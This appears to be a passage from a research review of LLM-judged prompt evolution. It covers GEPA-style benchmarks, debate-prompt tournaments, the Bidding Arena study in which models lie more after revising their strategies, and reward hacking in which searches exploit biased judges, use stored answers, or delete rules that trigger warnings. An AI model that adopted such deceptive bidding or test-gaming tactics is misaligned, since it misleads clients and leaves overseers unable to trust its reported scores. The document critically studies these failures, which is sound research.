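- PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking the user's private details.

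Scoring on the test questions did not use the gate judge's verdicts. In the table, the same Qwen3-8B model answers and judges. Its step-by-step thinking mode is off in the first three score columns and on in the last three.

| Task | GEPA | Adaptive Focus | Soft Elo | GEPA, thinking | Adaptive Focus, thinking | Soft Elo, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
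| IFBench | 78.3 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 82.2 |
| HoVer | 50.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| PUPA | 62.1 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 79.2 | 66.0 | 64.6 |

The largest changes are losses. Soft Elo scored 17.7 points below GEPA on HotpotQA, and with thinking on, both versions scored more than 13 points below GEPA on PUPA. PUPA's score combines the quality of the reply with how much private information leaks, and none of the three rubrics mentions privacy. This omission may explain part of the PUPA losses but not all of them, because Adaptive Focus beat GEPA on PUPA in all four other set-ups.

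The gains are smaller than they look because the tests are short. HoVer and HotpotQA have 50 test questions each, and IFBench and PUPA have 30 each. Soft Elo's 10-point gain on HoVer amounts to five more correct answers. If HoVer's claims are evenly split between supported and unsupported, guessing would also score about 50 percent, so GEPA's evolved prompt may have been no better than chance.

IFBench has another weakness. A prompt that a judge-gated search evolved for HotpotQA scored 81.1 on IFBench, higher than the 78.3 of the prompt GEPA evolved for IFBench itself. The researchers attribute this to permissive scoring. Adaptive Focus still scored almost 8 points higher than the HotpotQA prompt, but a gain of two or three points on IFBench is weak evidence of better instruction following.

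They treat the results on two sets of math problems only as a check. The best result, a rise from 40 to 60 percent on a high-school competition with thinking on, is a gain of three problems out of 15. On the other set, Soft Elo solved three fewer problems out of 30 than GEPA.

### Reporting the best of six versions

The researchers' main claim is that the judge matches or beats the labelled gate in all 20 combinations of four tasks and five models (counting the two Qwen3-8B modes separately). To support it, they compare the highest score among six versions of their method in each combination with a single GEPA score. A developer with no labels would not know which of the six versions scored highest, so she could not select it.

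The method would look good under this rule even if the judge made no difference. If all seven scores came from equally good methods and differed only by luck, GEPA would score highest one time in seven, so the best of the six others would beat it in about 17 of 20 combinations.

The size of the lead has the same problem. The researchers repeated Soft Elo three times with Qwen3-8B, and its scores on these four tasks typically varied by about 4 points from run to run. With that much random variation, the best of six equal methods would beat a seventh by about 5 points on average. The best version actually leads by an average of 6.4 points.

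The next table compares each version with GEPA across all 20 combinations. Two of the versions add three solved examples to the judge's prompt, one with their labelled scores and one without.

| Version | Labels used to choose parents | Better | Equal | Worse | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric or examples | Yes | 11 | 1 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Judge with examples, no scores | Yes | 8 | 0 | 12 | −1.2 |
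| Judge with scored examples | Yes | 13 | 1 | 6 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | Yes | 17 | 0 | 3 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo | No | 11 | 2 | 7 | +0.7 |
| Soft Elo | No | 12 | 1 | 7 | +0.6 |
| Best of the six each time | Varies | 20 | 0 | 0 | +6.4 |

Adaptive Focus by itself beat GEPA in 17 of 20 comparisons. That would be very unlikely if it were no better than GEPA, although the comparisons are not independent because the five models were tested on the same four tasks. The researchers do not report repeated runs of either method. Soft Elo did about as well as GEPA on average because its large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

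On HoVer, Soft Elo scored 56, 58 and 60 in the three repeated runs, so the 60.0 in the main results is at the top of that range. The average of 58 is still 8 points above GEPA's single score. On HotpotQA, the three runs scored 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2, all well below GEPA's 77.0.

### Labels that remain in the search

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* describes Soft Elo as completely reward-free during evolution. But for every version, the reported test score is that of the candidate that scored highest on the labelled validation set. In the HoVer run that reached 60.0, the final prompt had the highest validation score of 189 candidates. Without labels, the program would have had to return the candidate with the highest Elo rating, and the researchers do not report how well that candidate did.

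The writing step may also still use labels, because the researchers leave it at each system's default. GEPA's default gives the writing model scores and feedback calculated from labels. As in Feedback Descent's molecule experiment, much of Soft Elo's progress could come from that feedback rather than the verdicts.

It is not entirely clear whether the judge replaced GEPA's labelled gate. The main text states that it did, but two appendices place the judge after the labelled check and require a child to pass both before it reaches the validation set. If the appendices are correct, the experiment tested a second filter rather than a replacement.

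The cost figures fit the main text better. Apart from validation, each round takes seven model calls: one to rewrite the prompt, three to run the parent and three to run the child. Three judge calls would raise the cost by at most 43 percent. The paper reports that the versions without Elo cost about 70 percent more than GEPA, so more children must have reached the validation set. A second filter would have reduced that number. In the runs the paper details, about half of all children entered the pool.

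Both sides of the comparison had few labels. The Accenture experiments used 30 validation examples for each benchmark, whereas Agrawal and colleagues used 300 for HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer, and 111 for PUPA. The Accenture researchers chose this limit because labels are expensive, and they acknowledge that any method that selects on a small validation set can choose wrongly. Their results may not apply to a developer who has several hundred labels.

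A developer with no labels cannot use Adaptive Focus, because it chooses parents by validation scores. She could use Soft Elo, but would have to pick the final prompt herself or trust the ratings. Keeping a few dozen labelled examples for choosing parents and the final prompt appears to work better than a fully label-free search.

### A judge from another model family

In the main experiments, each model judged its own replies. To test whether the results depended on this, the researchers kept Qwen3-8B as the agent and replaced the judge with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4. The best of the six versions again matched or beat GEPA on all four tasks with Haiku, and on three of four with Gemma-4. The table shows the difference between GEPA's score and that of each of the two main versions.

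| Version and judge | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Focus, Qwen3-8B | +1.5 | +10.6 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Adaptive Focus, Haiku 4.5 | +3.5 | +8.6 | +5.0 | −1.1 |
| Adaptive Focus, Gemma-4 | −0.6 | +5.6 | +6.0 | −2.8 |
| Soft Elo, Qwen3-8B | −17.7 | +7.8 | +10.0 | −3.4 |
| Soft Elo, Haiku 4.5 | −17.9 | +8.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Soft Elo, Gemma-4 | −16.7 | +10.0 | +3.0 | −7.1 |

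Adaptive Focus keeps most of its advantage when another model judges, so its gains do not depend on a model judging itself. Soft Elo's 10-point gain on HoVer shrinks to one question with Haiku and about one and a half questions with Gemma-4. Its loss on HotpotQA is nearly the same with all three judges, which suggests that the judge is not the cause. Weak parent selection may be the cause, but Soft Elo beat GEPA on HotpotQA with the larger Qwen3-32B and with gpt-oss-20b, so the loss does not occur with every agent.

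The researchers also gave four prompts evolved with Qwen3-8B to the other agents. They concluded that the prompts mostly carry over, but in seven of 12 tests the borrowed prompt did worse than the one GEPA had evolved for that agent. On IFBench, Gemma-4 scored 47.2 with the borrowed prompt and 88.9 with its own. A developer who changes her chatbot's model should expect to run the search again.

### Programs with a calculated score

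On programming tasks, ADRS and ShinkaEvolve normally use a program's calculated score to decide whether to accept it and to choose parents. The researchers tested four tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent: packing circles into a square, processing a signal, scheduling database transactions and counting prime numbers. They ran circle packing in both systems and each of the other tasks in one. They tested these five setups with Qwen3-8B and with Haiku 4.5 as the judge, for a total of ten comparisons.

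With the judge as the gate and no calculated score to guide the choice of parents, the search beat the normal system in four comparisons and lost in six. The largest loss was on scheduling with Haiku, where the score fell by 14 percent. When the search still used the full score to choose parents, the version with the judge won six comparisons, tied one and lost three. It did especially well on circle packing, where the total radius of the circles rose to about 2.25 in every comparison, up from between 1.79 and 2.05.

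The normal system has no judge, so its scores in the Qwen and Haiku rows should differ only by chance. On circle packing they differ by 0.12 or 0.13, less than the smallest gain of 0.20. On scheduling they differ by about 4 percent, as much as the larger of the two losses in the version that kept the full score. The circle-packing improvement is therefore probably real, but it comes from adding a judge to a calculated score, not from removing the score.

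Pairwise verdicts also did better than pointwise scores from the same judge. The pairwise gate without a calculated score won eight of the ten comparisons against a version in which the judge graded each program separately, and tied one. But that version also used the grades to choose the parents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate.

The share of programs the gate rejects varies from run to run. In one circle-packing run, the judge accepted 351 programs and rejected 459. In a scheduling run that kept the full score, it accepted 910 and rejected 76. Because 92 percent of children passed the gate in that run, selection must have come almost entirely from the calculated score. Developers can spot this early by logging their own gate's acceptance rate.

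## Does selection by a judge favour truth or deception?

Selecting whichever reply convinces the judge could favour accurate replies, because they are easier to defend, or dishonest ones, because they can promise more. Two experiments seem to give opposite results. In a debating tournament, prompts with higher win rates also led the judge to the correct answer more often. In a contest for contracts, language models lied more after learning from their results.

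However, the first experiment counted the judge's correct answers but not the debaters' lies, while the second counted lies but did not check whether the judge picked the better bidder. Both results could therefore hold in the same system.

### DebateQD: evolving prompts that win debates

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateQD, a program that evolves prompts for debating. Two copies of a Qwen 2.5 model, each following one of the competing prompts, read an article and debate a question about it. One defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one. A judge from the same model family reads the debate but not the article, and picks the answer that seems right.

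The search starts with 35 prompts, five in each of seven styles: rationality, social proof, authority, sympathy, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. They range from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You lie". Prompts of all styles play each other, but selection happens within each style. The program drops the lower-rated half of each style, and a model writes replacements based on the survivors. This keeps the population varied, because a weak style cannot die out. Whether deception works must therefore be judged by the ratings of the deceptive prompts, not by their survival.

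In the inept style, the program drops the winners and keeps the losers. This group is a control, since its ratings should fall if the tournament can detect bad debating.

The matches follow the Swiss system used in chess, which pairs prompts that have similar records and have not yet faced each other. With 35 prompts, this takes six rounds and about 100 matches, instead of the 595 needed to match every pair. Each match has four versions, so that each prompt argues for both the correct and the wrong answer, going first once and second once for each answer. The program adds up the judge's probabilities across the four versions, so neither the speaking order nor the easier side favours one prompt. Each argument can have at most 150 words, which limits verbosity bias.

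### Ratings and accuracy rise together

In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the average rating of the rationality prompts rose by 69 percent, to over 750, by generation 16. The gain is about 300 Elo points, which is a better measure than the percentage. A prompt rated 300 points above its opponent would win about 85 percent of their matches. The inept prompts' ratings fell and stayed below 300.

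The inept group is a weak test of selection, because the writing model was also told to produce counterproductive prompts. In a second, more useful control, Reedi and colleagues had a model write as many prompts as the evolutionary run would produce, using only the original examples. Excluding the inept style, these prompts had an average rating of 412, compared with 544 for the evolved ones.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had two copies of the same prompt debate each other and recorded how often the judge chose the correct answer. Across prompts evolved with the 7B model and 10 questions, accuracy on test questions correlated with Elo at 0.892.

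Winning more debates does not automatically raise this kind of accuracy. Suppose each prompt has a persuasive strength p, and defending the correct answer gives an advantage t. When prompt i defends the correct answer against prompt j, the log-odds that the judge chooses correctly are

p_i − p_j + t

If both debaters use the same prompt, their strengths cancel and the judge's accuracy depends only on t. With t = 0.4, the judge is right 60 percent of the time, however persuasive the prompt is. Accuracy reaches 70 percent only if t rises to about 0.85, which could happen, for example, if the evolved prompts lead debaters to quote evidence that only the correct side has. The correlation is therefore evidence that, in this setting, the more persuasive prompts also help the judge identify the correct side.

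The strength of that evidence depends on what produced the correlation. The calculation covers all styles, presumably including the inept one. A cluster of prompts that lose debates and also confuse the judge could produce a high correlation even if Elo and accuracy were unrelated among the other prompts. Ten questions also measure accuracy only coarsely.

### Persuasion compared with truth as the goal

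Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts for truth. In that version, two prompts form a team, and the team's rating rises when its debate leads the judge to the correct answer. The researchers then compared the generalization gaps of the 15 highest-rated candidates from each version. The gap is accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new ones, so a large positive gap means the search overfitted its training questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

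| Model size | Questions | Evolved for persuasion | Evolved for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3 | −2.27 (−5.28 to 1.19) | 11.67 (3.33 to 18.89) |
| 7B | 5 | −2.77 (−5.73 to 0.31) | 4.67 (−0.11 to 8.67) |
| 7B | 10 | −1.08 (−2.10 to −0.14) | 4.75 (0.33 to 9.08) |
| 7B | 100 | −0.37 (−0.84 to 0.08) | 0.22 (−1.68 to 2.12) |
| 32B | 3 | 1.52 (−0.23 to 3.12) | 3.33 (−3.89 to 11.11) |
| 32B | 5 | −1.92 (−3.62 to −0.03) | 0.00 (−7.33 to 7.67) |
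| 32B | 10 | 0.04 (−0.22 to 0.27) | 2.45 (1.81 to 3.12) |
| 32B | 100 | −0.29 (−0.65 to 0.09) | −1.90 (−3.23 to −0.48) |
| 72B | 3 | −7.11 (−8.54 to −5.73) | 2.59 (−2.22 to 7.41) |
| 72B | 5 | −2.27 (−3.57 to −1.07) | −6.00 (−9.00 to −3.00) |
| 72B | 10 | −0.71 (−1.35 to −0.16) | 2.33 (0.17 to 4.42) |
| 72B | 100 | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.12) | 2.77 (2.03 to 3.42) |

The paper's headline advantage of 13.94 points comes from the first row, where the search used three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion has the lower gap by 0.6 points at 7B and 3.2 at 72B, while truth has the lower gap by 1.6 at 32B. The intervals appear to come from resampling the 15 finalists, so they leave out the chance variation in which questions fell into the training and test sets, which matters a great deal with only three questions in each.

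One would also expect a small gap from a search that never uses the correct answers, since it has no labels to overfit. Prompts chosen at random would have no gap on average either. The important measure is accuracy on the new questions, where prompts evolved for persuasion often matched or beat those evolved for truth. Reedi and colleagues attribute this to the goal alone, but the instructions to the writing model also differed. One version asked for a single persuasive prompt, and the other asked for a pair of truth-seeking prompts.

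The tournament did not eliminate deception. In the run where the rationality prompts led most of the time, the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal, because doing so can reward deceptive strategies.

The printed examples suggest that claiming authority works better than inventing data. At the start, the prompt "You invent data" had a rating of 332, the lowest of the five deception prompts. The prompts that evolved by generation 20 had ratings between 614 and 663, and they told the debater to present itself as a leading authority and to claim overwhelming expert consensus. An opponent who has read the article can use it to refute invented data, but not to check a claim to expertise. This explanation is an inference, since nobody counted the false statements in the debates.

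### Bidding for contracts

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) did count them in *Evolving Deception*. Their Bidding Arena contains 50 scenarios in which two language models compete for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real skills, costs and deadlines. In one example, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Bidder A would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and bidder B needs 10 days but would charge at least $6,500. Neither can bid honestly and meet both of the client's conditions.

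GPT-4o plays the client and picks the winner based only on the bidders' statements. It also serves separately as the auditor, comparing every statement with the bidder's private profile. Two human experts checked 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice in 96 percent of them. They also mostly agreed with the auditor about which turns contained deception.

The paper's main measure of lying is deception density, the share of a bidder's turns that contain at least one false claim. The paper also reports the share of sessions with any false claim and the average number of false claims per session.

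What Ying and colleagues call evolution is a single revision. A bidder reads the record of its session and the outcome, reflects on what went wrong and rewrites its own instructions once. There is no population, and no candidate dies out. The judge's verdict affects the new strategy only as feedback. The researchers compare three versions of the reflection step:

- Neutral: the bidder may change its approach in any way that helps it reach its goal.
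- Honesty-guided: it should win by being the best option and should not lie, because getting caught would ruin its reputation.
- Deception-guided: it should win at all costs and use deceptive tactics if they help.

The table shows deception density and win rates before and after a neutral revision in two settings. The bidders' original instructions allowed them to misrepresent their profiles in one setting and did not mention deception in the other.

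| Model | Density, lying allowed | Win rate, lying allowed | Density, lying not mentioned | Win rate, lying not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.06 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.04 → 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.46 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.12 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.44 |
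| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.32 |

Density and win rates rose in all 12 comparisons. Gemini's density rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when it had explicit permission to lie, so this result does not show an honest model learning to lie. The setting that does not mention lying is better evidence of drift, and there Gemini's density rose from 0.54 to 0.70.

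The consistent rise in density is more credible than any single value, because the exact densities are hard to interpret. The figures before revision are the same as those from an experiment with one turn per session, where density should equal the share of sessions containing a lie. Yet for Gemini the paper reports a density of 0.72 and a share of 0.94. The revision procedure uses five turns per session, so a density of 0.82 would mean at least 4.1 false claims per session, but the paper reports 3.72.

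The causal link between deception and winning is also uncertain. Nearly every bidder had lost before it revised its strategy, and a model told that it lost may promise more next time whether or not the judge prefers liars. The models did often choose deception knowingly, though. In a smaller experiment, Gemini explicitly opted for it in its reflections 80 percent of the time under neutral revision, and Qwen did so 60 percent of the time.

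### Honesty-guided bidders and unseen contracts

That smaller experiment compared the three kinds of revision on 10 scenarios, using three models that were all allowed to lie. Honesty-guided Gemini won every contract and deception-guided Kimi won 90 percent, so winning did not require an instruction to deceive.

It may still have required deception. Honesty-guided revision reduced density to about 0.40, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7 under neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret this rise as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of false claims, so the honesty-guided bidders were telling more lies in fewer turns.

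The researchers then tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Unrevised bidders had win rates of 0.11 to 0.22. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won in all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen had a win rate of 0.67. The researchers conclude that deception is a general skill and that honesty has to fit each case. This is plausible, since a promise to meet any deadline works for any client. But Qwen's two versions differed by three scenarios out of nine, and the honesty-guided one still won at least three times as often as the unrevised bidders.

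### An opponent who can expose a lie

Neither experiment shows why the two results differ, but some possible causes have been tested separately. One is the presence of an opponent who can reply. Suppose an honest bid wins 50 percent of the time, an unexposed lie 70 percent, and an exposed lie 10 percent. Lying then wins more often than honesty only if the chance of exposure is below one in three.

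In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested competing messages with no reply from the opponent. Two small open models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and simulated readers chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model's adapter weights on the winning messages. Harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

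The increases were large in relative terms but started from low levels. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7 to at most 4.8 percent. But in Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8 to as low as 5.5 percent. In one case, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while its win rate barely changed, so persuasion cannot explain every increase.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, directly tested the effect of having an opponent. They trained a Gemini model's weights on math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a criticism by the same model that wrote the solution, now acting as an opponent and rewarded more when the solution lost. They used known answers to measure the results but not to train the model.

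Without the critic, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy eventually fell. Both held up for much longer with the critic, and peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without it. In a preliminary test with no critic, the model learned to exploit a judge that saw two solutions side by side even faster than one that read a single solution. Showing the judge a rival answer therefore does not replace a critic that looks for errors, and an ordinary pairwise judge, like the one in the houseplant example, has only the rival answer.

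Critics can also mislead the judge. The critic won almost every match by writing long criticisms until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no benefit in preliminary tests. This may be one reason DebateQD worked, since its debating prompts evolved against each other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that criticism helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing errors and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the study, judges received criticism from untrained critics on programming and logic tasks with checkable answers. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge markedly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, mostly by stopping it from approving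 wrong ones. In the other two it made no difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

The Bidding Arena also has a version in which bidders can challenge each other over several turns but do not revise their strategies. Its results cover seven pairs of models in two settings. The winner had the higher deception density in eight of the 14 contests, about what chance would produce, so lying more had no clear effect on winning.

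### Access to the facts

A challenge is more effective if the challenger knows the truth. Both debaters in DebateQD have read the article, so each can quote the passage that contradicts the other. A bidder can question its rival's deadline but has never seen the rival's profile. This difference could explain why cross-examination did little to punish liars, although Ying and colleagues did not test this explanation.

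Debaters also give the judge information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts earlier studies in which debate helped more than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of DebateQD's accuracy may therefore come from debaters reporting the article's contents to a judge that would otherwise have to guess. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were also more accurate after hearing two sides than after hearing one adviser.

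### A correct answer and honest criteria

Every DebateQD match has one correct answer, which the article supports, so a debater on the correct side can win by telling the truth. In the website example, neither bidder can honestly meet the client's conditions, so there is no correct side. This may be the largest difference between the experiments, but neither varied it.

The wording of the criteria only partly explains whether selection favours truth or deception. DebateQD's judge just chooses the view that seems right. The client in the Bidding Arena judges trustworthiness by whether a bidder sounded professional, consistent and reliable, and also considers whether the bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A bidder that needs 21 days can make that promise only by lying. Although the criteria mention trust, they still reward the false promise because the client has no evidence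 to check it against.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The Bidding Arena could test these explanations together, because it has private facts and an auditor. The test would need three kinds of opponent: one that cannot reply, one that can reply but cannot see the rival's profile, and one that can do both. In half the scenarios, one bidder should actually meet the client's conditions. Half the clients should have criteria that penalize claims not backed by evidence such as past work or a binding penalty for delay. Combining these choices gives 12 experimental conditions.

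| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fear of challenge is enough | Lying falls once the opponent can reply, even without the facts |
| The opponent needs the facts | Lying falls only when the opponent has also seen the profile |
| The truth needs a side that can win | Lying falls when one bidder meets the conditions |
| The criteria matter | Lying falls when the client penalizes claims without evidence |

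Each condition should start from the same prompts and run for several generations of real selection. It should also be repeated in several independent runs, because all the prompts in one run share ancestors. The researcher should record the share of turns with a false claim and how often the contract goes to the bidder that can fulfil it. The second measure is needed to tell whether the judge chooses well despite the lies. The auditor should be a different model from the client, so that the two do not overlook the same lies.

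Every condition also needs a control in which a coin toss picks the winner, to separate the judge's influence from the effect of rewriting. The DEEVO experiments lacked this control.

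## When selection exploits the judge's errors

A chatbot can win a comparison through length, formatting or a phrase the judge favours, even if its answer is no better. Selection then spreads the trait whether or not it helps users. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system raises its measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

Over repeated selection, the judge's random errors slow the search, but a bias toward a trait that children inherit makes the search select for that trait as well as for quality.

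### Why bias accumulates and noise does not

Suppose a candidate's judged score is its true quality plus a trait the judge likes, such as elaborate wording. A biased judge's pairwise verdicts measure such a sum. Across the population, quality and the trait are independent and follow bell curves, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for the trait. The program keeps the 20 percent of candidates with the highest judged scores.

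In a large population, the top 20 percent of a bell curve average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, a number that breeders call the selection intensity. The judged score has a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118. Quality and the trait share the gain in proportion to their variances:

gain in quality = 1.40 × 1 / 1.118 = 1.25

gain in the trait = 1.40 × 0.25 / 1.118 = 0.31

Late in the search, the variance in quality among the candidates has fallen to 0.1. The trait's variance is still 0.25, so the judged score has a standard deviation of √0.35, or 0.592. Survivors now gain 0.24 in quality and 0.59 in the trait. The judged score is still rising, but 71 percent of the rise comes from the trait.

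If we replace the trait with random error of the same variance, redrawn each time the judge scores a candidate, the survivors are lucky as well as good. Their scores therefore overstate their quality, but their children do not inherit the luck. The table shows what the children inherit in each case.

| Judge's error | Quality, early | Trait, early | Quality, late | Trait, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
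| None | 1.40 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Random | 1.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Favours a trait | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Random error and bias slow the improvement in quality equally, but more judging helps only when the error is random. With ten times as many verdicts per candidate, the late gain in quality rises from 0.24 to 0.40 if the error is random and stays at 0.24 if it is a bias.

The calculation assumes that children on average match their parents in both quality and the trait. If rewriting loses half of each gain, progress is slower, but the proportions stay the same. If a plain instruction to elaborate survives rewriting better than a subtle one that improves the advice, the trait's share grows.

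The late figures also assume that rewriting keeps producing new variation in the trait but little in quality. If the program only copied survivors without rewriting them, quality would still account for four-fifths of every further gain. The assumption is plausible because a language model can always make replies more elaborate but eventually runs out of ways to make them better.

So far the trait has been harmless. Suppose instead that each unit of it lowers a reply's real value by half a unit, and the judge's score doesn't reflect the loss. Early survivors still gain 1.10 in real value, but late ones lose 0.06 while their judged scores rise by 0.83. With a fixed bias, the search can therefore improve the chatbot at first and then damage it.

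Developers often check a judge by its overall correlation with reference scores, which can lead them to expect much faster progress from the search than they get. The GPT-5 scores that Landesberg tested had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. The overall figure is higher largely because some prompts get better replies from every candidate, and recognizing those prompts doesn't help in choosing between candidates.

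### Training, selecting and prompting against the same judge

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing against a flawed judge: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Its numbers come from an exact calculation with five possible outputs, not from experiments with language models. Judge A overrates two rare outputs, and judge B overrates the most common one.

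| Output | Chance at the start | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For training, Wahi multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of the product of its judged score and a strength setting, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For selection, Wahi draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest judged score. For prompting, Wahi uses a single parameter, limited by a cap, to shift probability toward either end of the list.

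The next table gives average judged and true quality. Wahi reports some of these values, and the rest follow from the same formulas.

| Method | Judged by A | True, with A | Judged by B | True, with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Training, strongest setting | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Selection, best of 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Selection, best of 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
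| Prompting, dial at its limit | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

With judge A, moderate optimization works well. Training reaches a true quality of 0.67 at a middle setting, and selection does best with eight outputs. With more optimization, rare, overrated outputs dominate. The output that judge A scores highest out of 100 gets a nearly perfect score but is slightly worse than one picked at random. Prompting avoids most of this decline because the cap prevents it from concentrating on output e.

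With judge B, all three methods fail because the bad output is already common, so even a small shift toward it is enough. Prompting is therefore not safer in general. Its better result with judge A also depends on a cap that Wahi chose for the illustration, and a real prompt has no such adjustable setting.

Wahi gives a second example, in which the method that stays closer to the original behaviour exploits the judge more. One of two methods changes a model's behaviour about 20 times as much as the other, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The judge overstates quality more after the smaller change, because that change moves toward the judge's error while the larger one moves away from it. Rules about the size of prompt edits have the same problem, because one added sentence can transform a chatbot's replies and a long addition may do almost nothing.

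To evolve chatbots, the program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and selects among the results. If the judge tends to pick chatbots with a rare fault, that fault can become common in one generation and give the next a worse starting point. Wahi therefore recommends testing prompting and selection together, even if each has passed its own test.

### When to stop

Stopping early would have preserved most of the benefit with judge A. But the judged score rises from 0.78 to 0.95 while true quality falls from 0.68 to 0.29, so it can't be used to decide when to stop, and neither can DEEVO's Elo ratings. Wahi concludes that a stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality that the search cannot optimize.

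Every few generations, the developer can have both the judge and people compare the current leader with an earlier one. If the judge prefers the current leader in 70 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 50, most of the apparent progress comes from exploiting the judge's errors. A hundred votes are enough to detect a gap that large, but not one of a few points.

The first check should come early, because an error like judge B's lowers quality from the start. Human votes have biases too, and people may favor confident replies as much as a judge does. Where mistakes are serious, the developer needs experts or known answers to check the replies.

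Repeated checks gradually become part of the search. If the developer checks 20 generations against human votes and keeps the one that scores best, she has selected partly for luck in those votes. Her estimate of the final chatbot's quality should come from messages and votes she has not used for any earlier decision.

### Production failures and fixed checks

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of prompt searches for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The searches used ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each.

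One failure closely matches the calculation above. A judge favoured certain standard terms when marking written explanations. The search found a prompt that made the system use those terms in every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. Wahi noticed the problem because the suite measured defect-finding separately from the judge's marks for the explanations.

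Searches also exploited flaws in evaluations that did not depend on a judge's taste. Some runs had access to stored answers and scored 100 percent on a suite where a run without them scored 68.1 percent. A labeling mistake made correct warnings count as errors, so the search deleted the rules that produced those warnings. A broken prompt won because the scoring program replaced unreadable output with an average grade. Developers who replace a judge with labels or calculated scores therefore still need to prevent the search from exploiting them.

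Wahi responded by letting fixed rules overrule the language model that reviews each change. Before applying a change, the program limits the number of edits and added examples, rejects instructions to use forbidden tools, and confirms that the prompt still produces the required format. After applying it, the program reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen. The system also runs without access to stored results, and each test suite can include a case that no candidate could pass without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

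These safeguards intervened 13 times in about 50 rounds. Six interventions undid changes that the reviewing model had approved, including one change that had cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The reviewer had read the new instructions but had not seen how the system behaved with them. This is another reason to show a judge only the replies, as PrefPO does.

The count of 13 probably overstates how many bad changes the rules stopped. Two rejections were for adding too many examples, but the writing model had been told a higher limit than the program enforced. The count also includes the broken prompt, which, according to the paper, only a human audit caught. Undoing a change when the pass rate falls would not have stopped the prompt full of favoured terms, because that prompt raised the pass rate.

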